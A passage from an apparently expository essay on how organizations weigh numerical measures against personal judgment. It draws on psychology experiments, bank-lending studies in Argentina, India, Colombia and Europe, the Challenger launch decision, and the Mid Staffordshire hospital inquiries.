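Two further experiments measured ease by asking participants, after they chose, how comfortable, confident and at ease they had felt using each piece of information. Participants gave higher ratings to information shown as a number. When the team adjusted for these ratings, the shift fell from 29.5 points to 25.6 in one experiment and from 35.4 to 29.0 in the other, so measured ease accounted for 13 percent of the effect in the first and 18 percent in the second. The real share could be larger if the three survey questions were a crude measure of ease, or smaller, since people who had relied on a number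 may have concluded afterwards that it must have been easy to use.

In the national sample, 602 Americans rated their own comfort with numbers on a six-point scale, answering questions such as how good they were at calculating a 15 percent tip. They also took a short test of how well they understood numbers. Each extra point on the comfort scale added about 10 points to the shift, which averaged 30, but test scores made no detectable difference to it.

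These results suggest that the bias occurs mainly in people who feel comfortable with numbers, whether or not they are good at using them, though one might expect it mainly in people who are bad with numbers and easily impressed by them. If the pattern also holds among professionals, an organization that promotes people for being comfortable with data may be choosing decision-makers who are especially prone to the bias. But the team described this analysis as exploratory, and its sample was a cross-section of the public.

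### Numbers that carry little weight

People can use a figure only if they can tell whether it is high or low. For *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students how much they would pay for used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered an average of $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller. Among students who saw only one, the average offer was $24 for the smaller and $20 for the larger.

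Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number meant little to them without a second dictionary for comparison. A torn cover is obviously a defect. Hsee calls an attribute easy to evaluate if people can tell how good a value is without comparing it with another. People give such attributes more weight, and hard-to-evaluate ones less, when they judge options one at a time rather than side by side.

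In his next study, both attributes were numbers. He asked 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer who would use a computer language called KY. Candidate A had written 10 programs in KY and had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5. Candidate B had written 70 programs and had an average of 3.0. The students attended the same university as the candidates, so they knew what the grades meant, but most had little idea how experienced someone is after 10 or 70 programs. Those who saw only one candidate offered more to A. Those who saw both offered somewhat more to B, although that difference alone could be due to chance.

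The number of programs was more direct evidence than grades of whether someone could do the job, and it was just as countable. People still gave it less weight when they had nothing to compare it with. Legibility therefore depends on what the reader knows as well as on the format. An executive who receives one monthly report at a time may overlook an important figure because the report doesn't include last year's.

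People can also favor the worse of two options because they rely on the attribute that is easiest to judge. In one study in Hsee (1998), people who saw the sets separately valued 24 intact dishes more highly than 31 intact dishes with a few broken ones. The larger set included all 24 dishes from the smaller one, so a buyer could have thrown away the broken pieces and been better off. The preference reversed when people saw the two sets together. A review by Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein describes similar reversals in many other studies.

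Chang and colleagues' hotel experiments are partly consistent with this. In a supplementary version, each participant saw only one hotel and said whether they would book it. For Hotel Luxe, 72.4 percent said yes when the rating was given as a number and 40.2 percent when the price was. The fixation therefore doesn't require two options, perhaps because participants knew the range of prices and ratings and could compare the hotel with that. For Hotel Milton, however, format made no significant difference, although its low price should have attracted more bookings when given as a number.

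Side-by-side comparison can also lead people to overestimate how much a numerical difference will affect their happiness (Hsee and Zhang 2004). Hsee and Zhang describe a person choosing between an interesting job that pays $60,000 a year and a tedious one that pays $70,000. The $10,000 stands out when the person sees both offers together, but they will live with only one salary and won't have the other to compare it with every day. A committee could make a similar mistake when it compares two suppliers on a spreadsheet, since the staff will use only one of them.

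### When the measure replaces the goal

In the experiments so far, people weigh numbers against other information about the same options. Surrogation, which means treating a measure as if it were the goal itself, needs only one goal and one measure. Suppose a bank wants loyal customers and measures their loyalty with a monthly survey. A branch manager who surrogates comes to think of the survey score as loyalty itself, and might coach customers on how to answer while sincerely believing that the branch is doing well.

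Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, studied how pay affects surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as though it were the strategy it represents. Participants acting as company managers were more likely to do this if their pay depended on a single measure of the strategy than if it depended on several. Several measures will sometimes disagree, which may remind managers that none of them is the strategy itself. In a later experiment, the same researchers found that managers surrogated less if they had helped to choose the strategy.

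A manager who surrogates no longer distinguishes the measure from the goal, whereas the worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model knows that unmeasured work matters. Ending the bonus should correct the worker's neglect, but it may not help if the manager still believes that a good score means a loyal customer.

Unlike most of Chang and colleagues' experiments, these involved pay. They compared ways of paying people rather than comparing numerical goals with verbal ones, so they don't establish that numbers cause the confusion. A manager could presumably also confuse a verbal standard with the goal it represents, for example by treating a certificate of good practice as good practice.

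### Having to justify the decision

Chang and colleagues' participants did not have to explain their choices to a boss or a court, but in Porter's account, officials rely on numbers because outsiders demand such explanations. Psychologists have studied this pressure by telling some participants, but not others, that they will have to justify their judgments to someone. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews these experiments.

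The effects of accountability depend on the audience and on when people learn they will be held accountable. If people know what the audience thinks, they tend to move toward its opinion, much as Prendergast's yes-men do. If they learn they are accountable only after committing themselves, they tend to defend what they have already decided. Accountability encourages more careful and self-critical thought mainly when people learn of it before they form an opinion and don't know the audience's views. It also helps if they expect the audience to be well informed, to care about accuracy, and to judge how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out.

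People who think carefully can still be swayed by irrelevant information. In a 1989 experiment, Tetlock and Boettger asked participants to predict students' grades from useful information, such as weekly study hours, mixed with irrelevant details. The irrelevant details made the predictions less extreme. The effect was stronger among participants who expected to justify their predictions, apparently because they tried to take account of everything, including what they should have ignored.

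This suggests that scrutiny alone doesn't push officials toward numbers. An official who answers to a legislature that wants figures will probably rely on figures, while one who answers to a panel of experienced surgeons may rely on clinical judgment. This is compatible with Porter's account, but the accountability experiments don't test it directly because they mostly varied the audience, not the format of the evidence.

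The paid hiring task could be adapted to do so. Researchers could tell half the participants that they will have to defend their choice to a stranger, then compare how much the numerical score shifts each group's choices. If the 12-point shift were larger in the group told this, the need to defend a decision would add to the effect of easy comparison. If it were smaller, the surveys would overstate how strongly format affects people who have to defend their decisions.

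## Bank lending records and the distance between observer and decider

Participants in those experiments had no colleagues to rely on or superiors to persuade. In a large bank, one employee often visits the borrower and another decides how much to lend. The loan file contains the borrower's accounts, the visiting employee's opinion of the borrower's managers, and the level at which the bank approved the loan. The bank later learns whether the borrower repaid. With enough files, a researcher can estimate how much each kind of evidence affected the loan, and whether this changed when the decider was further from the employee who had met the borrower.

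*Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (Liberti and Mian, 2008) uses the files of all 424 corporate clients of a large multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. Each client had annual sales above 50 million pesos, then worth $50 million, and the average credit line was $16.6 million.

The bank's manual specified what loan officers had to collect. The objective part of the file came mostly from audited accounts and covered debt, profits, cash flow and the firm's size. For the subjective part, the officer visited the firm, interviewed its managers and graded it from 1 to 7 on 18 qualities, such as how professional the managers were and whether they could act decisively. The bank combined the measures in each part into an index. Liberti and Mian used these indices, so they could not choose measures to suit their hypothesis.

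The officer's grades were still soft information, even though they were numbers, because nobody else could check them. Both parts of the file reached the approver as numbers, so if approvers discounted only the officer's grades, a preference for numbers over words can't be the reason.

### How the weights changed

The bank had five levels of authority. Loan officers approved 27 percent of the loans themselves, officers one level up approved another 37 percent, and the rest went to levels 3, 4 and 5. The table compares a firm one standard deviation above average on one index with a firm that is average on both indexes.

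| Stronger on | Extra credit when level 1 or 2 approved | Extra credit when level 3, 4 or 5 approved |
|---|---|---|
| The loan officer's grades | 51% | −2% |
| Accounts and size | −4% | 123% |

The two small figures are indistinguishable from zero. Approvers near the bottom of the hierarchy relied on the officer's opinion and gave the accounts no separate weight, while approvers higher up did the reverse.

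Higher levels received larger loans and firms with poor credit records or in volatile industries, and they may have relied more on accounts because accounts are a better guide to such firms. But the bank used its manual to assign each application to a level before the officer began the detailed assessment, based on 19 characteristics such as the size and maturity of the loan. When Liberti and Mian applied the manual by hand, they reproduced the actual level for all 424 firms.

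Rules like these have cutoffs, which allow much the same comparison as the grade thresholds for Vietnamese hamlets. If the weight given to the accounts jumps between nearly identical firms on either side of a cutoff, the likely reason is the change of approver. Liberti and Mian let the weight on each index vary smoothly with all 19 characteristics, so their estimates depended on the jumps. They also compared firms assessed by the same loan officer, in case the bank had given its best officers the loans they could approve themselves.

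The shift remained in both checks. A one-standard-deviation improvement in grades multiplied credit by about half as much at the higher levels as at the lower ones (95 percent interval, 0.3 to 0.9). For accounts and size, the ratio was about 2.3 (interval, 1.3 to 3.9). A firm could still have reduced its request to stay below a cutoff, so Liberti and Mian (2006), in an earlier draft of *Estimating The Effect Of Hierarchies On Information Use*, dropped firms near the margin between levels, and the result held.

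The study shows that approvers at different levels weighed the information differently, but it doesn't establish which of them were right. Liberti and Mian suggest that local approvers may have ignored the accounts because the officer's grades already reflected them. They found no systematic difference in later defaults or profits between firms approved at high and low levels. That is weak evidence either way, since Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001 and the files omit applicants the bank rejected.

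### Proximity and familiarity

The weight given to the officer's message hardly changed between levels 1 and 2, dropped sharply at level 3, and then stayed about the same through level 5. If every layer had garbled the message a little, the weight should have fallen gradually across all five levels.

Liberti and Mian attribute this to where people worked. Level 2 approvers always worked in the same branch as the loan officer, and those at levels 4 and 5 never did. At level 3, the approver worked in the officer's branch for 17 firms and elsewhere for 37, so comparing these two groups holds rank constant. Approvers in another branch gave more weight to the accounts and less to the officer's grades than those in the same branch. With only 54 firms, though, the estimates are rough. The difference for accounts is barely significant, and the one for the officer's grades could easily be due to chance.

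Time spent at the bank seemed to help too. The higher levels discounted a loan officer's grades much less when the officer had been there for at least seven years. A recruitment committee may likewise trust a recommendation more if its members have often dealt with the professor who wrote it. But the result for loan officers is no longer significant if the cutoff is the median of six years instead of seven.

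Higher levels discounted grades for management and competitive position more than grades for matters such as debt policy or access to bank loans, which an outsider could partly check. The two estimates are too imprecise to be sure that they differ, but the direction is consistent with readers discounting opinions they can't verify.

Contact between the loan officer and the approver could preserve soft information in two ways. An approver who talks to the officer every day learns what that officer's grades mean and can ask about them. Or the officer may investigate more carefully when a close colleague will use the findings, which is closer to Stein's model of why people stop gathering information they can't prove. Officers knew from the start who would decide, so the files can't show whether distant approvers received less informative grades or trusted equally good ones less. Liberti and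 Mian lean toward the first explanation, but they also cite earlier work by Liberti in which loan officers with more formal authority put more effort into collecting soft information.

They think deliberate distortion is less likely, because an officer who slants information for a superior should do so at level 2 as well. That argument isn't conclusive, since people may be less willing to mislead someone they see every day, or less able to get away with it.

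### Adding a manager to Indian bank branches

A state-owned Indian bank with roughly 2,000 branches provides better evidence on outcomes. Its head office set fixed thresholds for a branch's total deposits and loans. A branch that stayed above the threshold for two years moved up a level and got a more senior manager, and one that stayed below it moved down. In *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, Skrastins and Vig (2019) compared the roughly 500 branches that changed level between 1999 and early 2006 with branches that didn't.

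The study focused on first-time individual borrowers with loans under 500,000 rupees (about $11,000). A junior manager could approve such a loan in any branch, but once a branch was upgraded, a senior manager in the same building could overrule the decision. Head office set the interest rate, so branches had discretion mainly over whom to lend to and how much.

After a branch gained a layer, its new lending to these borrowers fell by 9.9 percent. It made 4.5 percent fewer loans, and the average loan was 5.4 percent smaller. Although the branch lent less, the share of lending that fell at least 60 days behind within a year rose by 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 4.2 percent. The return on loans fell by one percentage point, from an average of 7 percent. When Skrastins and Vig compared branches only with others in the same district and quarter, the rise in late payment was smaller,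 at 0.9 points, but still clear.

Loans also became more alike. Suppose two borrowers have the same income, and a manager who knows them both lends 80,000 rupees to the reliable one and 20,000 to the other. A manager who knows only their incomes might lend 50,000 to each, which is the same total but puts more money with the borrower who won't repay. After an upgrade, the standard deviation of loan sizes fell by 9.5 percent. Part of the drop reflects smaller loans, but the loans were also more uniform after Skrastins and Vig adjusted for collateral, maturity and type of loan.

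For larger loans, however, the upgrade moved the decision closer to the borrower. Previously the branch had to post the file to a regional office, which for the smallest branches was 131 kilometers away on average, and a decision took about two months instead of ten days. The new manager could decide these loans in the branch. The chance that a branch made such a loan in a given quarter rose by about a fifth, and the loans became less uniform. Both changes fit the idea that decisions use more local knowledge when the decider is close to the borrower, and they are hard to explain if senior managers simply dislike judgment.

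Skrastins and Vig inferred from what happened to the loans that information was lost. Unlike Liberti and Mian, they didn't observe anyone's opinion of a borrower. A new manager's inexperience doesn't seem to explain the result, because replacing a manager without adding a layer had no such effect. But upgraded branches may have paid more attention to large borrowers and become careless with small ones, in which case the added layer would have done harm without blocking any information.

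Removing a management layer didn't clearly undo the damage. Among downgraded branches, the estimated changes in late payment, returns and lending were too small to distinguish from zero. Skrastins and Vig think this is because the bank could not easily move surplus staff elsewhere, and they found larger effects when another branch in the district was expanding at about the same time. Still, these results offer little evidence that an organization can recover lost judgment by cutting management layers.

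The bank may also have been right to add the layers. Within a branch, better results on large loans didn't make up for the losses on small ones, but regional offices had fewer files to process and could do other work. The bank's profits rose during the period, and it opened branches in 43 districts that had never had a bank. Without a comparable bank that kept its old structure, nobody can tell how much the reorganization contributed.

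#### Where bribery was common

A manager who can lend on a personal impression can also lend in return for a bribe. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, surveyed Indian households about bribes they had paid for banking services, mostly to get loans. The share who had paid a bribe ranged from 1.2 percent in West Bengal to 39.2 percent in Bihar.

The harm from an extra layer was smaller in more corrupt states. Skrastins and Vig estimate that adding a layer lowers the return on loans by about 2.3 points at West Bengal's low level of bribery and raises it by about 1.2 points at Bihar's high level. The effect turns positive when roughly a quarter of households report paying bribes. These states differ in many other ways, so the exact threshold is not very informative. But the pattern supports the argument that limits on discretion protect people from favoritism, and suggests that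 this protection can be worth more to the bank than the knowledge it loses.

### Giving a score to people who know the borrower

In these two banks, distance weakened judgment. In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2015) tested whether a credit score weakens it even when the person who met the borrower is in the room. They ran a randomized trial at BancaMia, a Colombian bank whose average loan was under $1,300.

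BancaMia's customers were mostly tiny businesses without audited accounts. A loan officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunch and multiplying by the price of a meal. The officer then took the application to a committee that included the branch manager. If the committee couldn't decide, it referred the case to a regional manager or sent the officer back for more information.

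The bank had developed a credit score that predicted default. For four months, in eight branches, the researchers randomly assigned each application to one of three procedures once it reached the committee. For some applications, the committee decided without the score, as usual. For others, it saw the score from the start. For the rest, it had to record a decision before seeing the score, knowing that the score would appear immediately afterward.

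Without a score, committees failed to decide on 11 percent of applications. In Paravisini and Schoar's 2012 draft, *The Information and Agency Effects of Scores*, seeing the score reduced this share by 3.3 percentage points, which was only marginally significant. The 2015 version reports a reduction of more than 40 percent. With the score, committees also spent about 37 seconds longer on each application, on top of an average of 4.7 minutes, mostly on hard cases.

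Under the third procedure, about three-quarters of the improvement came before anyone saw the score, and committees almost never changed their decision afterward. The score therefore helped mainly because people expected to see it. Officers may be more forthcoming when colleagues are about to see an independent estimate, or committee members may be less afraid of a decision that the score might support. Paravisini and Schoar couldn't identify the exact mechanism, but pay wasn't part of it, since the bank didn't tie anyone's compensation to the score.

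This is almost the opposite of what the McNamara fallacy would lead us to expect. The number led people to use more of what they already knew, and branches made more decisions themselves instead of sending them to a regional manager who had never met the borrower. Default rates and profits improved in the eight branches compared with similar branches outside the trial. That comparison wasn't randomized, although the researchers, not the bank, chose the branches and the timing. Among the randomized applications, the 2012 draft found no significant difference in defaults.

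Two features of the trial may explain why the score didn't crowd out judgment. The score was partly based on judgment, because its inputs included the loan officer's opinion of how well the owner knew the business and how organized it was. It was also added to a discussion in which the officer could still disagree. The trial didn't test what happens when a bank sends only the score to head office, and four months was too short to find out whether officers would learn which answers produce a good score.

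### Turning an impression into a score

Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016), in *Hardening Soft Information*, studied a large European bank that had scored company borrowers for some time. Its loan officers added their own judgment by answering a fixed questionnaire, which a formula converted into part of the rating. They could also propose overriding the rating, but they had to give detailed written reasons and get approval from a unit at headquarters.

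Officers further from headquarters gave more favorable answers on the questionnaire and proposed fewer overrides. Filomeni and colleagues think remote officers were trying to improve their chances of bonuses and promotion by inflating their questionnaire answers, which nobody reviewed, and avoiding overrides, which would expose them to questions. If so, officers recorded their less honest judgments on the form and had reason to withhold the more informative ones.

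Even when two firms had the same final rating, the bank lent less to the one whose loan officer was further from the person approving the loan. Approvers may have been prejudiced against distant colleagues. Or distant officers may have inflated their answers, so that the same rating meant a weaker borrower and approvers were right to discount it. One could test this by checking whether firms with distant officers defaulted more often than firms with nearby officers and the same rating.

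Other banking research that Filomeni and colleagues review is just as divided over whether officers' judgment deserves more weight. At nine Swiss banks, officers often adjusted a client's rating after the client's finances changed, but their adjustments were largely unrelated to how the loans later performed. The officers seem to have been protecting clients from changes in interest rates. At German savings banks, officers overrode the automatic score to lend to long-standing customers, and those loans performed as well as comparable loans that had passed the cutoff. The pattern in written reasons also did not hold at a large American bank, where more remote officers wrote more detailed notes when they had real authority over the loan.

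### Which results apply outside banking

A bank can test how well its officers' opinions predict which loans will go bad, because it makes many similar loans and later learns the outcomes. Suppose 4 percent of the loans that officers like go bad, compared with 8 percent of those they doubt. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the bank needs about 550 loans of each kind. BancaMia issued more than 20,000 loans in October 2010, so it could make 1,100 in two days and then wait to see which went bad. A company that launches ten products a year would need more than a century to collect as many cases.

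Such a company can't build a score like BancaMia's, which was based on the repayment records of thousands of earlier borrowers. The company's figures may be just as easy to read even though nobody has checked whether they predict the outcome. The finding that a score improved people's decisions is therefore a poor guide to what happens when an organization adopts an untested measure. A lender also can't lose much more than it lent. Where a rare failure could destroy the organization, a small loss of warning information could matter far more than it did in India.

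The findings about distance depend less on repayment records. A manager in any large organization may have to interpret an opinion, such as a grade of 5 for professionalism, from someone they have never met. If the Argentine pattern holds elsewhere, moving the decider into the same office as the observer should help more than asking the observer for a numerical rating, which the bank's loan officers had already provided.

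## Inquiries into the Challenger launch and Mid Staffordshire hospital

On 27 January 1986, engineers advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger in the cold expected the next morning. Space shuttles had flown only 24 times, too few for NASA to check its engineers' judgment against past results, as a bank can check its loan officers'. Managers went ahead, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The fullest record of the argument is the testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

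### What the engineers feared

The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters were built from stacked segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, and the second was supposed to hold if the first failed. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work.

At ignition, pressure inside the booster opened a gap at the joint, and the rubber rings had to fill it almost instantly. Thiokol expected the second ring to seal if needed within 170 milliseconds, but thought it had only a slight chance of sealing after 330. Cold makes rubber stiff, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing the gap with a cold ring to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the first ring moved too slowly, hot gas could get past it when the second ring could no longer stop the gas.

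Boisjoly had seen signs of this on a flight in January 1985, when the O-rings were at an estimated 53°F, the lowest temperature so far. Gas had passed the first ring in two joints and turned the grease behind it jet black, over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. Gas also leaked on an October 1985 flight at 75°F, but the stain was light gray and covered an arc of only 30 to 40 degrees.

Tests of the rings at different temperatures gave mixed results. Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) describe one in which engineers squeezed a ring between two plates and then moved the plates apart. The ring kept contact at 100°F, but lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. Yet the rings had held when Thiokol fired whole motors on the ground at 47 to 50°F, and two tests with cold gas suggested that they would seal at 30°F, slightly above the 26 to 29°F forecast for the launch.

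### How Thiokol reversed its advice

Thirty-four people at three sites joined a telephone conference that began at about 8:45 p.m. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concerns, he said he couldn't. He had no data beyond what he was presenting, although he and a colleague had been trying to get more since October. According to his own account, hosted by the Online Ethics Center, NASA asked him several times to quantify his concerns. Someone also pointed out that the 75-degree flight had leaked. Boisjoly answered that he had inspected the hardware from both flights and the colder one was much worse.

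Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that this would create a new launch rule the night before a flight and might delay launches until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.

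Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly showed his photographs again and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint, but both stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend launching.

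Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready. That night he felt he had to show that it wasn't, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Nobody could have proved that, because five of the seals in question held even on Challenger, as the physicist and Commission member Richard Feynman observed.

When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The three officials who ran the launch and the shuttle program did not learn of the dispute before the launch. One of them, the launch director, testified that he wouldn't have launched below 53°F if he had known about it.

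Information about the cold had been lost before as it was passed up to senior reviewers. After the January 1985 flight, an 18-page briefing concluded that low temperature made leaks more likely. According to the Rogers Commission, the briefing was shortened to a one-page chart for NASA's top review, and the Commission found no mention of temperature at that level.

### Why unease was not admissible

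The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years in the archives of the accident, explains in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997) that NASA's engineers valued intuition and observation in the laboratory but required a quantitative analysis for a launch decision. Thiokol's charts were inadequate. Its engineers proposed a limit of 53°F, but the charts included data suggesting that the rings worked at 30°F and had problems at 75°F. Some of the charts came from earlier presentations in favor of launching. Thiokol's engineers had divided up the work to meet a deadline they had set themselves, and hadn't reviewed the charts together.

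In Vaughan's account, the managers were following NASA's rules that night. Requiring numbers from people who want to launch protects the crew, because the shuttle stays on the ground if the numbers are missing. But the managers required the same proof from people who wanted to wait, so missing numbers counted in favor of launching. Vaughan thinks the engineers' concern should have been enough to stop the flight, though she acknowledges this is easier to see in retrospect.

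Managers have reason to discount a claim they cannot check when it comes from an interested party, but Thiokol's warning was more credible because it went against what a major customer wanted. The Commission concluded that Thiokol changed its advice to accommodate Marshall. If so, Thiokol might have given in to commercial pressure even with better figures from Boisjoly.

NASA was also selective about numbers. *The Challenger Disaster* (IEEE Spectrum, 1989) describes the agency's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis, which estimates how likely an accident is, and quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." Mulloy relied instead on a measured safety margin. In tests, a ring could lose 0.125 inches of material and still seal, and the worst erosion in that type of joint had been 0.053 inches. But those tests were done at ordinary temperatures,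 so he could infer little from the margin about whether a cold ring would move in time to seal the joint.

### The flights left out of the comparison

Better evidence was available, but that night the managers compared temperatures only for flights with damaged O-rings. Those flights ranged from 53 to 75°F with no obvious pattern, so the leak at 75°F looked like a strong counterexample to the idea that cold caused the damage. When the Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights, damage was clearly more common at lower temperatures.

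| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data.

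The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis in 1989. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with another quantity, to data from 23 earlier launches. They estimated the probability of a catastrophic O-ring failure at 13 percent or more at 31°F, the temperature they used for Challenger, and about 2 percent at 60°F. A University of Waterloo teaching page uses their article to show what can happen when people judge a trend from only part of the data.

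On those figures, waiting for warmer weather would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points, which was worth a delay. But at a 13 percent risk, the seals would probably have held, so asking the engineers to prove that they would fail was the wrong test.

The 13 percent is uncertain because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than the coldest earlier flight. It is also unclear which temperature to use. The Commission text in the Los Angeles Times (1986) gives the air temperature at launch as 36°F, but earlier that morning workers had measured about 25°F on one booster and 8°F on part of the other. The statisticians also had the advantage of knowing which variable to examine.

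Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blamed the engineers in his book *Visual Explanations*. He argued that one scatterplot of damage against temperature for every flight would have stopped the launch. Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers had asked for the temperatures of past launches and never received them. They add that Tufte's graph mixes air and O-ring temperatures, and that its index of damage obscures the engineers' real fear, that a cold ring might not seal at all. Boisjoly, one of those colleagues, was defending his own conduct, but if the engineers didn't have the temperatures, they couldn't have drawn the graph that night. The Commission held both organizations responsible, since neither had analyzed the flight record in the year after the first cold launch.

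### Targets and complaints at Stafford Hospital

Stafford Hospital, in the English Midlands, was part of the Mid Staffordshire trust, a public body within the National Health Service. Robert Francis, a barrister, led two inquiries into the care patients received there between 2005 and 2009, and reported in 2010 and 2013. He heard of patients left in soiled bedding, and of others who couldn't reach their food or drink and got no help. In the 2013 report he mainly blamed the trust's board for not listening enough to patients and staff, and for putting waiting-time targets, its budget and its bid to become a foundation trust (a status with more independence from government) ahead of acceptable care.

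The best-known target required emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge 98 percent of patients within four hours. A visit that ended after three hours and fifty minutes met the target whether or not the patient had been treated properly. In 2007 Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the hospital's emergency department, reported that senior nurses were pressing staff to falsify waiting times. Managers didn't resolve her complaint. The trust was also trying to save about £10 million in 2006–07 and cut more than 150 posts without properly assessing the effect on patients.

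Patients' complaints reached the board largely as totals and categories. A director who read that the hospital had received twelve complaints about nursing care that month would not learn that one concerned a woman left for hours without water.

Outside bodies weren't much better informed. The Healthcare Commission, which then regulated the quality of care, based its annual ratings largely on what trusts declared about themselves. Monitor, which approved foundation trusts, looked mainly at finances and management. It approved Mid Staffordshire in February 2008, one month before the Healthcare Commission opened the investigation that exposed the hospital's failings.

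### How death rates started the investigation

The investigation began mainly because of statistics on deaths. A hospital's standardized mortality ratio is the number of patients who died as a percentage of the number expected given their ages, diagnoses and other characteristics. In April 2007 Dr Foster, a health information company, published a ratio of 127 for Mid Staffordshire, meaning 27 percent more deaths than expected.

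The trust and the regional health authority suspected that the trust's records were at fault. This was plausible, because a hospital that fails to record how ill its patients are will appear to have too many deaths. If 1,270 patients die and the expected number calculated from the records is 1,000, the ratio is 127. If poor records have understated expected deaths by a tenth, the true expected number is about 1,111 and the ratio falls to 114. Better records might therefore explain only about half of the excess. The authority commissioned academics to examine the method, but it could also have sent someone to inspect the wards.

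The Healthcare Commission had meanwhile received alerts about high death rates for particular groups of patients. It found the trust's explanations unconvincing and sent investigators, who learned that receptionists with no clinical training had been deciding how urgently emergency patients needed attention. Relatives had been describing poor care for some time. Julie Bailey, whose mother died at the hospital in 2007, had started the campaign group Cure the NHS. The regulator needed to know whether Stafford was worse than other hospitals, and it could make that comparison with the mortality ratio but not with individual letters.

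The hospital's mortality ratio was a good reason to investigate, but it didn't measure how many people had died because of poor care. Newspapers reported 400 to 1,200 excess deaths. Francis warned in 2010 that it would be unsafe to infer any number of avoidable deaths from such statistics.

At both NASA and Stafford, managers used one set of numbers to dismiss a warning that another set supported. The full flight record supported Boisjoly, but Mulloy relied on his erosion margin and the 75-degree leak. Stafford's board relied on waiting times and savings even though the death rates supported the relatives. A general preference for numbers can't explain why the trust was much more skeptical of its mortality ratio than of its waiting times. Managers seem to have favored figures that they already used to run the organization, or that matched what they hoped was true.

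This suggests asking what else should be true if the person giving the warning is right. If cold was damaging the seals, cold flights should have shown damage more often than warm ones, and NASA could have checked. Someone has to take the engineer's unease seriously enough to make such a check, even if he can't put a number on it.

### Warnings that nobody investigates

After a disaster, investigators search the files for people who foresaw it, and by then everyone knows which remarks mattered. Vaughan found that some Thiokol engineers had favored launching, but that only those who opposed it were called to testify. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the room had spoken in favor of launching, which is consistent with Vaughan's finding if the supporters kept quiet.

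Vaughan started with the common belief that managers had knowingly broken safety rules. In *Theorizing disaster*, she recounts how her own mistakes led her to find errors in the documentary record and reach a different explanation. The engineers who opposed the launch had repeatedly recommended flying with damaged O-rings. They had thought the cold of January 1985 was so unusual that it was unlikely to recur soon, and Boisjoly recalled "no scramble to get temperature data."

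The files also contain reassurance from people who opposed the launch. On the eve of the launch, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued against it. Seven weeks earlier, he had signed a letter asking NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although Thiokol was still working on a solution. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, told the Rogers Commission that he did so "because I was asked to do it." An official who read the letter in December 1985 would have had little reason to expect Thiokol to oppose a launch in January.

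Warnings also leave little record when no disaster follows. In December 1985 Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it fixed the seals. The shuttle Columbia flew on 12 January with erosion in three joints and returned safely. If Challenger had also returned safely, Boisjoly's warning might have looked like a false alarm. If the risk was 13 percent, a safe return would have happened about 87 percent of the time, even though he was right to object. With so few flights, NASA could have judged the engineers more fairly by how close each flight came to failure than by how many of their warnings came true.

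According to Vaughan, engineers had never before recommended against a launch on the eve of a flight. The rarity of Boisjoly's warning was a reason for NASA to take it more seriously, and it means that the common objection that experts who are always worried will sometimes be right doesn't apply here.

In 2013, after Francis's second report, Bruce Keogh, the medical director of the National Health Service in England, led a government review of 14 hospital trusts whose mortality ratios had been high for two years. Reviewers found problems at all of them, and regulators put 11 into special measures, a program of close supervision. The review is better evidence than Stafford alone that a high ratio is worth investigating, because Keogh chose the trusts by their ratios and not because of a known scandal. But he didn't review trusts with ordinary ratios, so nobody knows how many of those would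 have failed too.

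## When numbers deserve to beat expert judgment

Keogh used a statistic to decide which hospitals to examine, then sent people to find out what was wrong with them. Psychologists have compared experts' predictions with statistical ones since the 1950s. When an expert and a simple formula predict the same outcome from the same facts, the formula nearly always does at least as well. These results are the strongest argument against the usual lesson of the McNamara fallacy, that organizations should trust experienced people more and figures less.

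The American psychologist Paul Meehl started this research with a 1954 book that compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks about the facts and forms an opinion. In statistical prediction, a formula chosen in advance produces the forecast. Either method can use any kind of fact, so a psychiatrist's impression of a patient can go into a formula as a rating. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies, mostly of clinical psychologists. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the statistical forecasts were more accurate in almost every study, although the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had.

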